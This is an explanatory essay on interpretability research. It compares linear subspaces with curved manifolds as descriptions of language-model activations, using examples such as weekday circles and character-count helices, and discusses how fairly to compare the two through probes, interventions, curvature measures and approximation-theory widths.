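# Linear subspaces and nonlinear manifolds as descriptions of model activations, and how to compare them fairly

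## What is a linear or a curved description of model activations?

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output by studying its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each stage of processing. A vector can have thousands of entries, so researchers look for a shorter description. A linear description picks a few straight directions in the space of activations and records how far each activation extends along them. A curved description records each activation's position on a curved line or surface. Curved descriptions can be more compact, but they are hard to compare fairly with linear ones because the maps that produce them are more flexible, and a flexible enough map can fit data for reasons that have little to do with the network.

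### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the examples come from transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the residual stream connects these layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Here, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position for one input.

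Because layers pass information by projecting and adding, they can keep different pieces of it in different parts of the space. But the individual entries of the vector have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole stream and the weight matrices to match, the model would behave identically. This is a good reason to look for directions rather than inspect entries one by one.

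### Flat subspaces and manifolds

An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space. The weighted sums of k independent directions form a linear subspace, which is a line through the origin for k = 1 and a plane through the origin for k = 2. An affine subspace is a linear subspace shifted away from the origin. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, write it as the set of points Lq + b, where the columns of L are k perpendicular unit directions, q holds k coefficients, and b is a fixed offset. Setting b to zero gives the linear subspace.

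The offset matters a good deal. Appapogu and colleagues drew random points from various descriptions of a concept such as animals or countries, pushed a model's activations towards those points, and scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for relevance, fluency, adherence to the prompt and variety. On the small model Gemma-3-1B, the best affine methods scored about 1.6. Points scattered around the concept's average activation, with no learned directions, scored 1.39, while methods using a single direction through the origin scored 1.04 or less. Using the average without learned directions did much worse on the other three models, so the directions matter too. Affine descriptions beat their zero-offset versions on all four models. Comparing a curve with a flat subspace that is forced through the origin therefore puts the subspace at an unfair disadvantage.

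A manifold is a set that looks flat from close enough, such as a circle, a helix or the surface of a sphere. Flat subspaces also fit this definition, so "nonlinear manifold" means one that is not an affine subspace. Two numbers describe a manifold's size. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways a point can move while staying on the manifold, and the span dimension is the dimension of the smallest affine subspace that contains the manifold.

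### The days of the week

The standard example is the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B the activations for the seven days sit around a circle in calendar order. In the idealised version, day number α (Monday 0, Sunday 6) has the position

circle(α) = [cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)].

Monday lies at (1, 0), Tuesday is about 51 degrees further around the ring, and one more step after Sunday returns to Monday. In the full activation space, the ring consists of the points b + r·cos θ·u + r·sin θ·v, where b is the centre, r is the radius, and u and v are perpendicular unit directions. The ring has span dimension two because u and v span the plane that contains it, and intrinsic dimension one because the angle θ alone determines a point's position on it.

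The same data can therefore be both "linear" and "curved". Engels and colleagues explain in a footnote that their features are linear in that a low-dimensional linear subspace contains them, and non-linear in that this subspace has more than one dimension. Their work prompted Chris Olah to revisit the terminology in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah wrote that an earlier Anthropic definition had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly, meaning that different features combine by addition and a more intense feature is the same vector scaled up. A ring can behave linearly without being one-dimensional, with its angle representing the meaning and its distance from zero representing the intensity. The GPT-2 data look roughly like this, since the radius varies with an "intensity" direction and the overall shape is closer to a cone than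 to a clean circle.

The disagreement is about which description to use. The plane's two coordinates can take any values, including those at the empty centre of the ring. An angle alone can describe only points on the ring, so using it is a stronger claim about which activations occur. A more modest option is to list seven separate points. Many curves pass through the same seven points, and any curve's path between them is interpolated. Olah suggested testing whether "midnight on Tuesday" lands between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence for a continuous representation. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran tests of this kind, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the weekday activations behave more like seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

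### Encoder, coordinates, decoder

Flat and curved descriptions can both be written as an encoder E, which maps an activation x to k coordinates z = E(x), and a decoder D, which maps coordinates back to an activation D(z). They differ in which of the two maps is linear (allowing for an offset).

In principal component analysis (PCA), the encoder E and decoder D are both affine. PCA finds the k perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, puts them in the columns of L, and sets b to the mean. Then E(x) = Lᵀ(x − b) and D(z) = Lz + b. With k = 2, PCA reproduces the ideal weekday ring exactly. With k = 1, it projects the ring onto a diameter, so points that mirror each other across that diameter coincide.

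A linear encoder can also be paired with a curved decoder. Pottier, Lesueur and Thorin (2026), in *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction*, use the example of a helix whose points are (sin 5t, cos 5t, t). The encoder reads off the height t, which is a linear operation, and the decoder computes the other two coordinates from it. One number is enough to describe each point, even though the helix spans three dimensions. Their trained model had an error of 0.34 on a scale where the worst of four designs scores 1000. A model with a nonlinear encoder and decoder had an error of about 50. It could in principle have matched the simpler design, but training did not reach that solution.

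This works only if the linear projection gives different points of the manifold different coordinates. A full circle fails this condition for k = 1, because two points of the circle project to almost every value on the diameter. Describing the weekday ring with one number therefore requires a nonlinear encoder, such as one that projects x onto the plane and computes the angle. The angle is still discontinuous at one point of the ring, where it jumps from 360 degrees back to 0.

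A general autoencoder uses neural networks for both maps and trains them together to minimise the average squared distance between x and D(E(x)). The remaining combination, a nonlinear encoder with a linear decoder, can only produce reconstructions in a flat subspace, whatever the encoder. Pottier and colleagues found that with few coordinates, its errors were almost identical to those of PCA. Sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, also have a linear decoder, but they use far more coordinates.

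| Description | Encoder | Decoder | Where reconstructions lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | linear | linear | a flat subspace |
| Helix, read by height | linear | nonlinear | a curve |
| Weekday ring, read by angle | nonlinear | nonlinear | a circle |
| General autoencoder | nonlinear | nonlinear | a surface of any shape the decoder can form |
| Sparse autoencoder | nonlinear | linear | sums of a few dictionary directions |

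The decoder matters most when researchers want to change an activation rather than summarise it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth closed curve s(u) through the average activations for the seven days of the week. To move a model from Tuesday to Friday, one can interpolate directly between the two activations, which cuts across the inside of the curve. One can also interpolate between the two values of u and decode the result with s, which follows the curve through Wednesday and Thursday.

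### The linear representation hypothesis

Many of the field's tools rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. A feature here is a property with a numerical value, such as how strongly a text concerns cats. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) attributes this formulation to the 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition* and traces the hypothesis's current popularity to that paper. The survey counts 447 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025.

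Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that each feature i is stored as a fixed vector aᵢ, and the activation f is the sum of these vectors weighted by the feature values zᵢ: f = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, or f = Az. The second, linear accessibility, is that each feature's value can be read out with a probe vector bᵢ, whose inner product with f recovers the value to within a small error ε: |bᵢ·f − zᵢ| < ε.

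A feature's storage vector and its probe vector can differ. Suppose a two-entry activation stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A text with cat value 2 and happy value 3 then has the activation (5, 3). Projecting it onto the cat direction gives 5 instead of 2, because the happy feature adds 3 to the first entry. Taking the dot product with the probe vector (1, −1) gives the correct value, 2, because this vector is perpendicular to the happy direction.

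The two claims also support different practices. If storage is linear, adding a multiple of a_cat raises the cat value without changing the other features. Steering by adding vectors assumes this. If readout is linear, simple probes will find the feature, and the next layer can read it in a single step. Garg and colleagues proved that linear readout needs more neurons than recovery by nonlinear methods, so linear storage does not guarantee linear readout. A feature can also be linearly readable without being linearly stored. On the helix, a linear probe recovers the height perfectly, but adding a vertical vector to a point generally moves it off the curve.

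If the sine and cosine also count as features of the helix, all three features are stored linearly, so whether the storage is linear depends heavily on the choice of features. For the weekday ring, both claims hold if the features are the cosine and sine of the day's angle, but both fail if the feature is the angle itself, since no fixed vector advances every day by one. Lee and colleagues give an example from a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99 per cent. They conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only once it specifies the model, the location in the network, the feature and the data. There are already counterexamples to the claim that every feature is a direction, while the weaker claim that some features are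 directions is consistent with almost any result.

### Three uses of a description

People use these descriptions to reconstruct activations, to predict a property of the input, and to change what the network does. To test reconstruction, they encode and decode the activations and measure the distance between the result and the original. This requires only the activations, while the other two uses require more.

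For prediction, researchers train a probe, a separate model that takes activations as input and outputs the property of interest. They collect activations from many inputs whose property they know, fit the probe on some of them, and measure its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, while a nonlinear probe may be a small neural network. To find the weekday ring, Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to their top five principal components and fitted a linear probe with two outputs, the cosine and sine of the day's angle.

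The basic tool for studying behaviour is transplantation, also called an interchange intervention. For example, the base prompt might be "Two days from Monday is" and the donor prompt the same text with Thursday in place of Monday. The researcher runs the donor and records its activation at the day's token, then runs the base, replaces chosen coordinates of its activation at that token with the donor's, and lets the network continue. If those coordinates carry the starting day and the network uses them, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. In a related method, the researcher sets the coordinates to a chosen value instead of using a donor.

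A description can work well for one of these uses and poorly for another. Gupta and colleagues recorded Llama's activations for prompts that combined 22 clock times with the seven days of the week. The direction of greatest variation mostly encoded the clock time, and the weekday ring lay in the plane of the next two principal components. A one-coordinate PCA would therefore give the best flat reconstruction possible with one number, but capture almost nothing about the day.

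Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a larger effect on behaviour. In early layers, Engels and colleagues usually changed the model's answer more by writing a new day into the two-dimensional circular subspace than by swapping all five top principal components, even though those five components contain the circular subspace and so capture at least as much of the variation. The two interventions were not fully matched, because the circular one also replaced the rest of the activation with its average, which removed any information about the original day stored there.

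The clock-time experiment also shows that a property of activations that predicts a variable may not control the model's behaviour. Early hours shifted a weekday's position on the ring towards the previous day and late hours shifted it towards the next, by at most 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. The angle therefore weakly predicts the hour, though phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Gupta and colleagues then pushed activations along the ring, up to halfway to the next day, in prompts where the model had to name an hour. The predicted hour moved by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along the early–late direction outside the ring moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

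## What curved structures have been found in model activations?

The weekday ring has only seven points, so what lies between them is open to argument. A quantity with many values is a better test of whether activations follow a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced one such quantity, the number of characters since the last line break, through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

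### Counting characters in a line

Many emails, code files and court rulings wrap their text at a fixed width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to estimate the width from earlier lines, subtract the number of characters already on the current line, and compare the remainder with the length of the next word. Each token reaches the model as an arbitrary number with no record of its length. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

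A linear probe on an early layer recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985 (R² is the share of the variance that a prediction accounts for). A linear probe can also recover the height of a helix perfectly, so this result doesn't show that the count lies along a straight line. The researchers started with one-dimensional probes and made little progress. They then found a way forward using a dictionary of ten million features, learned by a method related to the sparse autoencoder. Ten of these features responded to the position in the line, each over its own range. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts.

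The features' ranges overlap, which suggested a curve, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. The averages lie along a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components and has a more complicated shape in the next three. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Only two or three neighbouring features are active at a time, and interpolating between them covers all 150 values.

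Individual activations are less tidy than the averages. Probes trained to pick out the exact count had a typical error of five characters.

### From the count to a line break

The next step depends on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head multiplies the current activation by one matrix and each earlier activation by another, then takes the most information from the earlier tokens whose results have the largest inner product with the current token's result. In Haiku, the activation at a line-break token represents the width of the line it ends as a position on a separate curve.

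In the residual stream, the count curve and the width curve are only loosely aligned, with cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. The matrices of certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, map one curve onto the other with an offset, so that a count of i has a similarity close to 1 with a width slightly larger than i. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Because the offset applies all along the curve, the same head works for any line width.

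Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets. One head is not enough to tell how many characters remain on the line, since the first head's output is about the same with 5 left as with 17. Together, the heads' outputs add up to a curve in a plane on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Near the end of the network, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues placed this boundary using average activations and tested it on real text, where it ranked a true line break above another position 91 per cent of the time.

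Three kinds of intervention support the account.

- **Removal.** Deleting the count subspace at an early layer substantially worsened Haiku's predictions only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, the researchers deleted random subspaces of the same size.
- **Replacement.** In a prompt whose last line held 42 characters, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six-dimensional subspace, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.
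- **Distraction.** Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to the string "@@", a delimiter in files that record code changes. Inserting it into the prompt without changing the line's length disrupted the prediction. Of 180 two-character strings, most had a moderate effect. The few that did real damage were mostly code-related, and many of them also drew the heads' attention away from the line break.

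This is strong evidence that the subspace carries the count and that Haiku uses it, but weaker evidence for the curve itself. Every replacement used the average for a real count, so we would expect the same result if the counts were just 150 separate points in six dimensions. The boundary heads are better evidence for the curve, because a single matrix moves every count along by a similar amount, which generally wouldn't be possible if the 150 points were arranged arbitrarily.

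### Why the curve twists

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for representing the count in more than one dimension. First, fitting 150 distinguishable positions on a straight ray requires either very long vectors or very small gaps, while giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions (a later section works through the arithmetic). Second, a linear map in one dimension can only stretch and shift, so comparing the count with the line width would amount to multiplying them, and the product has no natural threshold at the end of the line. With more dimensions, a matrix can rotate one curve relative to the other.

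Neither reason explains why the curve ripples instead of forming a plain arc. The researchers explain the ripples with a toy model in which each position should be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions. In the best five-dimensional approximation, neighbours stay similar, but positions somewhat further apart become negatively similar, and those further still become positively similar again. The researchers call this pattern ringing, and it appears in Haiku's average activations, in the probes and in the dictionary features. A simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest, also settled into a rippled curve.

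The simulation contains no text, attention heads or line breaks. Rippled curves can therefore arise wherever many ordered values share a few dimensions, and finding one is little evidence of which algorithm uses it. In Haiku, the evidence for the algorithm comes from the weights and the interventions.

### A helix in a second model

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, looked for the same structure in Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights are public. At layer 5, three principal components captured 96.8 per cent of the variance of the average activations, and the averages again looked like a helix. The researchers then compared individual activations with an idealised version that places count v at

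(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T),

where T is the number of characters in one full turn. For counts from 20 to 150, this helix accounted for 69 per cent of the variance (R² = 0.69). When they extended the range to 300, the figure fell to 18 per cent.

The choice of T helps explain the drop. Todd and colleagues estimated it from the data as 155 characters, so counts from 20 to 150 cover only about five-sixths of a turn. A helix should keep turning, but this range is too short to show whether the activations do. When they looked beyond it, the activations did not make a second turn in those three dimensions. An arc with a slope would have described the original range about as well, without implying anything about the activations at a count of 200.

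The removal experiments support the helix less clearly. Deleting the top three principal components of the averages raised the typical line-break error at width 150 from 7.6 characters to 22.5, while deleting random directions had no effect. But the helix also appears in a second three-dimensional subspace, spanned by probes for the cosine, the sine and the count. Deleting that subspace had little effect at widths up to 150, although it raised the error at larger widths. Within the fitted range, then, the network depends heavily on only one of the two subspaces. A likely reason is that the probes find directions from which the count can be read, but the network can also store the count in other directions, which the deletion leaves intact.

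Todd and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to move its activations onto the ideal helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, which looks like good evidence that the helix matters. Their controls make it less impressive:

| Training target | Average error (characters) |
| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix, in the probe subspace | 7.3 |
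| Correct count, through one linear probe | 7.9 |
| Evenly spaced straight line | 8.4 |
| Ideal helix, in a random subspace | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix, in the principal-component subspace | 13.2 |

A straight line provides most of the benefit. Copying the improved helix coordinates back into the original model lowered the error only from 13.5 to 12.9, so most of the improvement lay outside the helix. Llama clearly uses the count and represents it along a curve, but this doesn't show that it counts by moving around a helix.

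### Circles, years and colours

Besides a circle for the days of the week, Engels and colleagues found one for the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Their interventions indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days or months. But a model can have a circle for the months without using it for addition. Sheridan Feucht and others later found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is four months after June?" largely by ordinary addition, a finding that Todd and colleagues build on. The model computes 6 + 4 with circular features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suit decimal numbers, instead of going round a circle of twelve.

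*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) explains why a network would arrange a concept on a curve. It starts by defining a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. Years, for example, lie on an interval, and hues lie on a circle. If each value has its own direction in activation space, and the correspondence is continuous, the directions must form a shape with the same topology, so an interval gives a curve, a circle gives a loop, and separate values give separate points.

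Their main theorem is that distances measured along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept, however much the curve bends. It assumes that the vectors have length one and that, for nearby values, their cosine similarity c depends only on the squared distance d² between the values, so that c = g(d²), with g(0) = 1 and a negative slope g′(0). Then c is roughly 1 + g′(0)d². The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2c, so the distance between them is roughly √(−2g′(0)) · d. Each small step in the concept therefore produces a step of proportional length along the curve, and adding up these steps gives the theorem.

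The bending is useful in this account too, because the next layer reads activations through linear projections. If the years lay on a simple arc, a projection could recover the year but not, for example, its square. Their construction winds the curve through p + 2 dimensions so that a linear readout can recover every polynomial in the year up to order p. This complements the explanation of Gurnee and colleagues, in which the extra dimensions also let linear operations do more.

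Modell and colleagues tested the theory on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve (rank correlation above 0.99), but the distances between them did not fit a linear timeline because recent years were too far apart. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, gave a correlation of 0.99 between predicted and measured distances. On that scale, the last decade of the century takes up more than four times as much of the curve as the first. They chose the logarithm after seeing the timeline fail, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than it would be if they had made the prediction in advance. Dates of the year also fitted well (0.97) and colours less well, but both came from a text-embedding model rather than from inside a language model that generates text.

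The weekday and month rings in Mistral 7B, the standard example of flat circles, are only roughly flat. Replotting them in three dimensions revealed a good deal of variation along the third dimension, which the usual top-down view had hidden.

### Scoring rival shapes

Looking at a plot and naming the shape is a poor way to choose between a circle, a horseshoe and a line. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turn the choice into a contest. Each candidate shape is a rule for how far apart two labelled activations should be. For dates rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with δ the gap between two of them, the rules include:

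- **Line:** the distance is δ, so 1 January and 31 December are as far apart as possible.
- **Circle:** the distance is 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)), the straight-line distance between two points on a ring, so those two dates almost touch.
- **Clusters:** the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't.

For each rule, the method finds the linear projection to three dimensions that best reproduces the target distances. It then scores the projection on held-out activations. The score, called stress, is the sum of squared errors in the distances divided by the sum of squared target distances. The method selects the shape with the lowest stress.

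The prompts described three people and asked which of them fitted some condition. In five instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the winners were mostly the same:

| Information in the prompt | Question | Winning shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | Who was first? | circle |
| Dates | Who was born in a given season? | clusters |
| Length of an event | Whose ends first? | logarithmic line |
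| Famous events, 1900 to 2000 | Who is oldest? | semicircle |
| Times of day | Who was last? | circle (semicircle in Gemma) |

The first two rows both concern dates, but the shape of the activations at the end of the prompt depends on the question. A claim such as "models represent dates on a circle" therefore needs to specify the token and the task.

Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels for event length to check that their method doesn't find shapes in any data. The fit was far worse with shuffled labels in all three models tested. Adding noise to two of the fitted dimensions reduced Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on date questions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

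Choosing between the shapes is harder. Their scores were often so close that cross-validation left ties, and the researchers had to resample the data 500 times to get a clear ranking. Close scores are expected, because a line and a semicircle with matching small steps differ by only 10 per cent in the distance between points half the range apart. The ranking also shows only that a shape fitted better than the other candidates. The researchers point out a further problem with the logarithmic lines, which is that the durations in their prompts were already spaced logarithmically.

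### Measuring curvature

A more direct approach is to measure how much a set of activations bends, which is commonly done in two ways. The first compares the distance along the manifold, called the geodesic distance, with the straight-line distance. On an ideal weekday ring of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart. The distance from Monday to Thursday is 2.60 through Tuesday and Wednesday and 1.95 in a straight line, so the ratio is 1.33. If the days lay on a straight line, the ratio would be 1. With real data, researchers usually estimate the geodesic distance by connecting each activation to its K nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest path through the resulting network, as Modell and colleagues did.

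The other way is to fit a flat subspace and measure the variance it leaves unexplained. The best line through the weekday ring leaves half the variance unexplained, and the best plane leaves none. If one coordinate is enough to locate a point but a flat fit needs two, the difference comes from curvature. For Haiku's character counts, one coordinate locates a point on the curve, but a six-dimensional subspace still leaves 5 per cent of the variance unexplained.

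Noise can distort both measures. Suppose points lie one unit apart on a straight line, and noise in many other dimensions adds 3 to the squared distance between any two of them. Neighbours are now √(1 + 3) = 2 units apart, but points 100 steps apart are still only √(10,000 + 3) ≈ 100 units apart. The route through every neighbour is therefore twice as long as the direct one, which makes the straight line appear strongly curved. The same noise leaves a residual after any flat fit. Noise can also hide curvature by bringing two distant parts of a curve close together, which creates a shortcut between them in the network of links. Modell and colleagues warn that such shortcuts cause enormous errors and that researchers often have to remove them by hand.

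Averaging activations removes noise but can create shapes that the individual activations don't have. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The activations stayed close to the direction of one day or the other and moved towards the centre of the ring as the uncertainty grew. An average over both groups would have been between the two days, where there were few activations.

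In ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same weekday scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius. Neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart, so the scatter filled much of the space between them. They then replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 of the radius and revealed seven separate clusters. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which shifted the activations for all seven days in the same way.

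Character counting carries a similar risk, because a count of 140 can occur only in text with wide lines, so averaging activations over many widths mixes the count with the width. Even if a network stored both along straight directions, the averages could still form a curve, because the typical width changes unevenly with the count. Gurnee and colleagues found that some of Haiku's count features do respond to line width, and they attribute their early failures partly to probes that mixed width with token position. Todd and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their probes on text of a single width.

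*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) shows that even a careful measurement of curvature can be difficult to interpret. Holonomy is the rotation an arrow picks up when you carry it around a closed loop without turning it. The arrow comes back unchanged on a flat sheet but rotated on a sphere. Richards measured this rotation per unit of area on small loops in Gemma 2 2B, using the next layer's effect to define lengths and angles. The measurement therefore describes how that layer bends the space around an activation, not how a set of activations bends.

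Richards predicted that planes spanned by two active dictionary features would show more holonomy than planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature. Richards fixed this hypothesis, the analysis and the threshold for a meaningful effect (25 per cent) before looking at the results from 390 starting points. The planes with two active features instead had about 26 per cent less holonomy (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 14 to 36 per cent less).

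Richards doesn't claim that meaningful directions are flatter, though without the advance commitment it would have been easy to present the result that way. The active pairs were also the most strongly activated ones, and matching the planes for size had moved the loops away from the original activations, typically by more than ten times the loop's radius. In a later check, differences in how much going around the loop distorted the arrows accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the gap, so the instrument may have picked up stretching and shear as well as curvature.

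## Does a curved description need fewer coordinates?

One coordinate along Haiku's character-count curve seems to replace six dimensions of a linear subspace. The size of this reduction depends on which encoders and decoders are allowed, because without restrictions one coordinate can describe any data.

### Widths

Approximation theory, the study of how well simple objects can stand in for complicated ones, has measures for this called widths. For a set K of activations, an encoder E maps each activation x to n coordinates, and a decoder D maps those coordinates back to an approximation of x. The error at x is the distance from x to D(E(x)). A width is the smallest worst-case error over K that any permitted encoder and decoder can achieve, and different widths permit different kinds of maps.

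| Width | Encoder | Decoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kolmogorov n-width, dₙ | linear | linear |
| Sensing number, sₙ | linear | any continuous map |
| Nonlinear width, δₙ | any continuous map | any continuous map |
| Stable width | Lipschitz | Lipschitz |

Each n-dimensional subspace has a point of K that lies furthest from it. The Kolmogorov width dₙ is the smallest such distance over all n-dimensional subspaces. In *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation*, Aghili, Ballout and colleagues (2026) give the ordering δₙ ≤ sₙ ≤ dₙ, which holds because a wider choice of maps cannot increase the error. They also note that shifting K can change dₙ but not the number of coordinates that a nonlinear decoder needs, which is another reason to centre the data first.

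A map is Lipschitz with constant γ if it never puts two points further apart than γ times their original distance. Cohen, DeVore and colleagues added this condition in *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (2020) so that small errors in the input or the code stay small in the output.

Without continuity, a single number can encode any point in the unit square. For example, interleaving the digits of (0.271, 0.835) gives 0.287315, and a decoder that reads alternate digits recovers both coordinates exactly. Interleaving works for any number of coordinates, so without continuity the width is zero for every n ≥ 1. Bensalah, Nouy and Soffo (2025), in *Nonlinear manifold approximation using compositional polynomial networks*, state this result and dismiss the methods behind it as unreasonable. The problem with interleaving is that neighbouring points can get distant codes. For example, (0.4999,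 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.0001 apart, but their codes are about 0.459 and 0.55.

On a finite sample, continuity excludes nothing. Project a thousand distinct activations onto a random direction, and almost certainly no two will land on the same value. Some continuous decoder passes through all thousand, so a linear encoder with one coordinate reconstructs the sample perfectly. Only new data or a limit on steepness can expose such a description. (A theorem on alignment maps, which a later section covers, relies on a similar freedom.)

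Even with a steepness limit, a nonlinear description can use few coordinates without saving any computation. Engineers know this problem from model reduction, which replaces slow simulations with faster approximations. Suppose a simulation depends on D parameters. Rim and Welper (2023), in *Performance bounds for Reduced Order Models with Application to Parametric Transport*, point out that the simulation itself is then a trivial decoder, since it turns the D parameters into the exact solution. In many problems, an encoder can also recover the parameters stably from the solution. In those problems, all the nonlinear widths are zero for n ≥ D, even though computing a solution takes as much work as before. Rim and Welper conclude that these widths are only partially informative, because they ignore computing time and storage.

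The same thing can happen with activations. A decoder could contain a copy of the network's early layers and take an encoding of the prompt as its code. Its reconstructions would be perfect, but we would learn nothing about the geometry from them. A small number of coordinates is therefore impressive only if the decoder is also simple, so a later section counts the storage the decoder needs.

### The circle

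On the unit circle, the best line through the centre has a worst-case error of 1, at the two points furthest from the line. A curved description with one continuous coordinate does no better. Franco, Manzoni and Zunino (2021), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Reduced Order Modelling*, prove this with the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, by which any continuous function from the circle to the real numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points.

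Let f be the encoder and let g(x) = f(x) − f(−x). Then g(−x) = −g(x), so g changes sign between any point and its opposite and must be zero somewhere along the way. Where g(x) = 0, the encoder gives x and −x the same code, so the decoder returns the same point for both. Since x and −x are 2 apart, the error for at least one of them is 1 or more, which is no better than the worst-case error of a decoder that always returns the centre. Both kinds of description therefore need two coordinates.

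A single angle can specify a point on the circle only because it jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. The jump doesn't harm reconstruction, because codes on either side of it decode to neighbouring points. But it can make arithmetic on the codes misleading, since the average of 359 and 1 is 180, on the far side of the circle.

You could reasonably object that an angle is a single coordinate, even though it wraps around. By the Lipschitz width, a measure Rim and Welper list, a circle does need only one coordinate. This measure drops the encoder and requires only a decoder of limited steepness that acts on a limited range of codes. The digit trick still fails, because such a decoder can only trace a curve of limited length, which can't pass close to every point in a square. Whether a circle needs one coordinate or two is therefore partly a convention, and researchers should state which convention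 they use when comparing descriptions.

Autoencoders are usually trained to minimise the average squared error, not the worst-case error. Suppose a continuous encoder follows the angle around 99 per cent of the circle, then returns to its starting value over the last 1 per cent. Points in that last stretch decode to places all around the circle, with an average squared error of about 2. Over the whole circle, the average is only about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for the best line, so this one-coordinate code accounts for 98 per cent of the variance despite the theorem. It can be detected by its steepness, because the encoder changes 99 times faster in the last stretch than elsewhere. With seven weekdays and no data between Sunday and Monday, the steep stretch could fall in that gap, and the average error would be zero.

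### The open helix

An open curve has no such obstacle. One example is a single turn of a helix, (cos 2πs, sin 2πs, s), with s running from 0 to 1. Franco and colleagues prove that if p parameters vary over a solid region and a continuous map sends no two settings of them to the same point, the resulting set needs exactly p continuous coordinates. The helix has one parameter, so it needs one coordinate, and its height can again serve as that coordinate.

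An exact flat description needs three coordinates, but an approximate one can use fewer. If s is spread evenly, the three principal components account for 51.1, 46.2 and 2.7 per cent of the variance. If losing 3 per cent of the variance is acceptable, the flat description needs two coordinates, compared with one for the curved description.

PCA would also be a bad way to find the single coordinate. None of the three principal components can identify a point on the helix by itself, because each takes the same value at different points. The height can, but it is a mixture of two of the components. PCA finds the directions with the most variance, which need not be the ones from which a decoder can recover everything else.

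Encoding a point by its height also amplifies errors. Over the full turn, a point travels 6.4 units along the curve while its height changes by only 1, so an error of 0.05 in the height moves the reconstruction by about 0.32. An encoder that used all three entries could remove much of this error.

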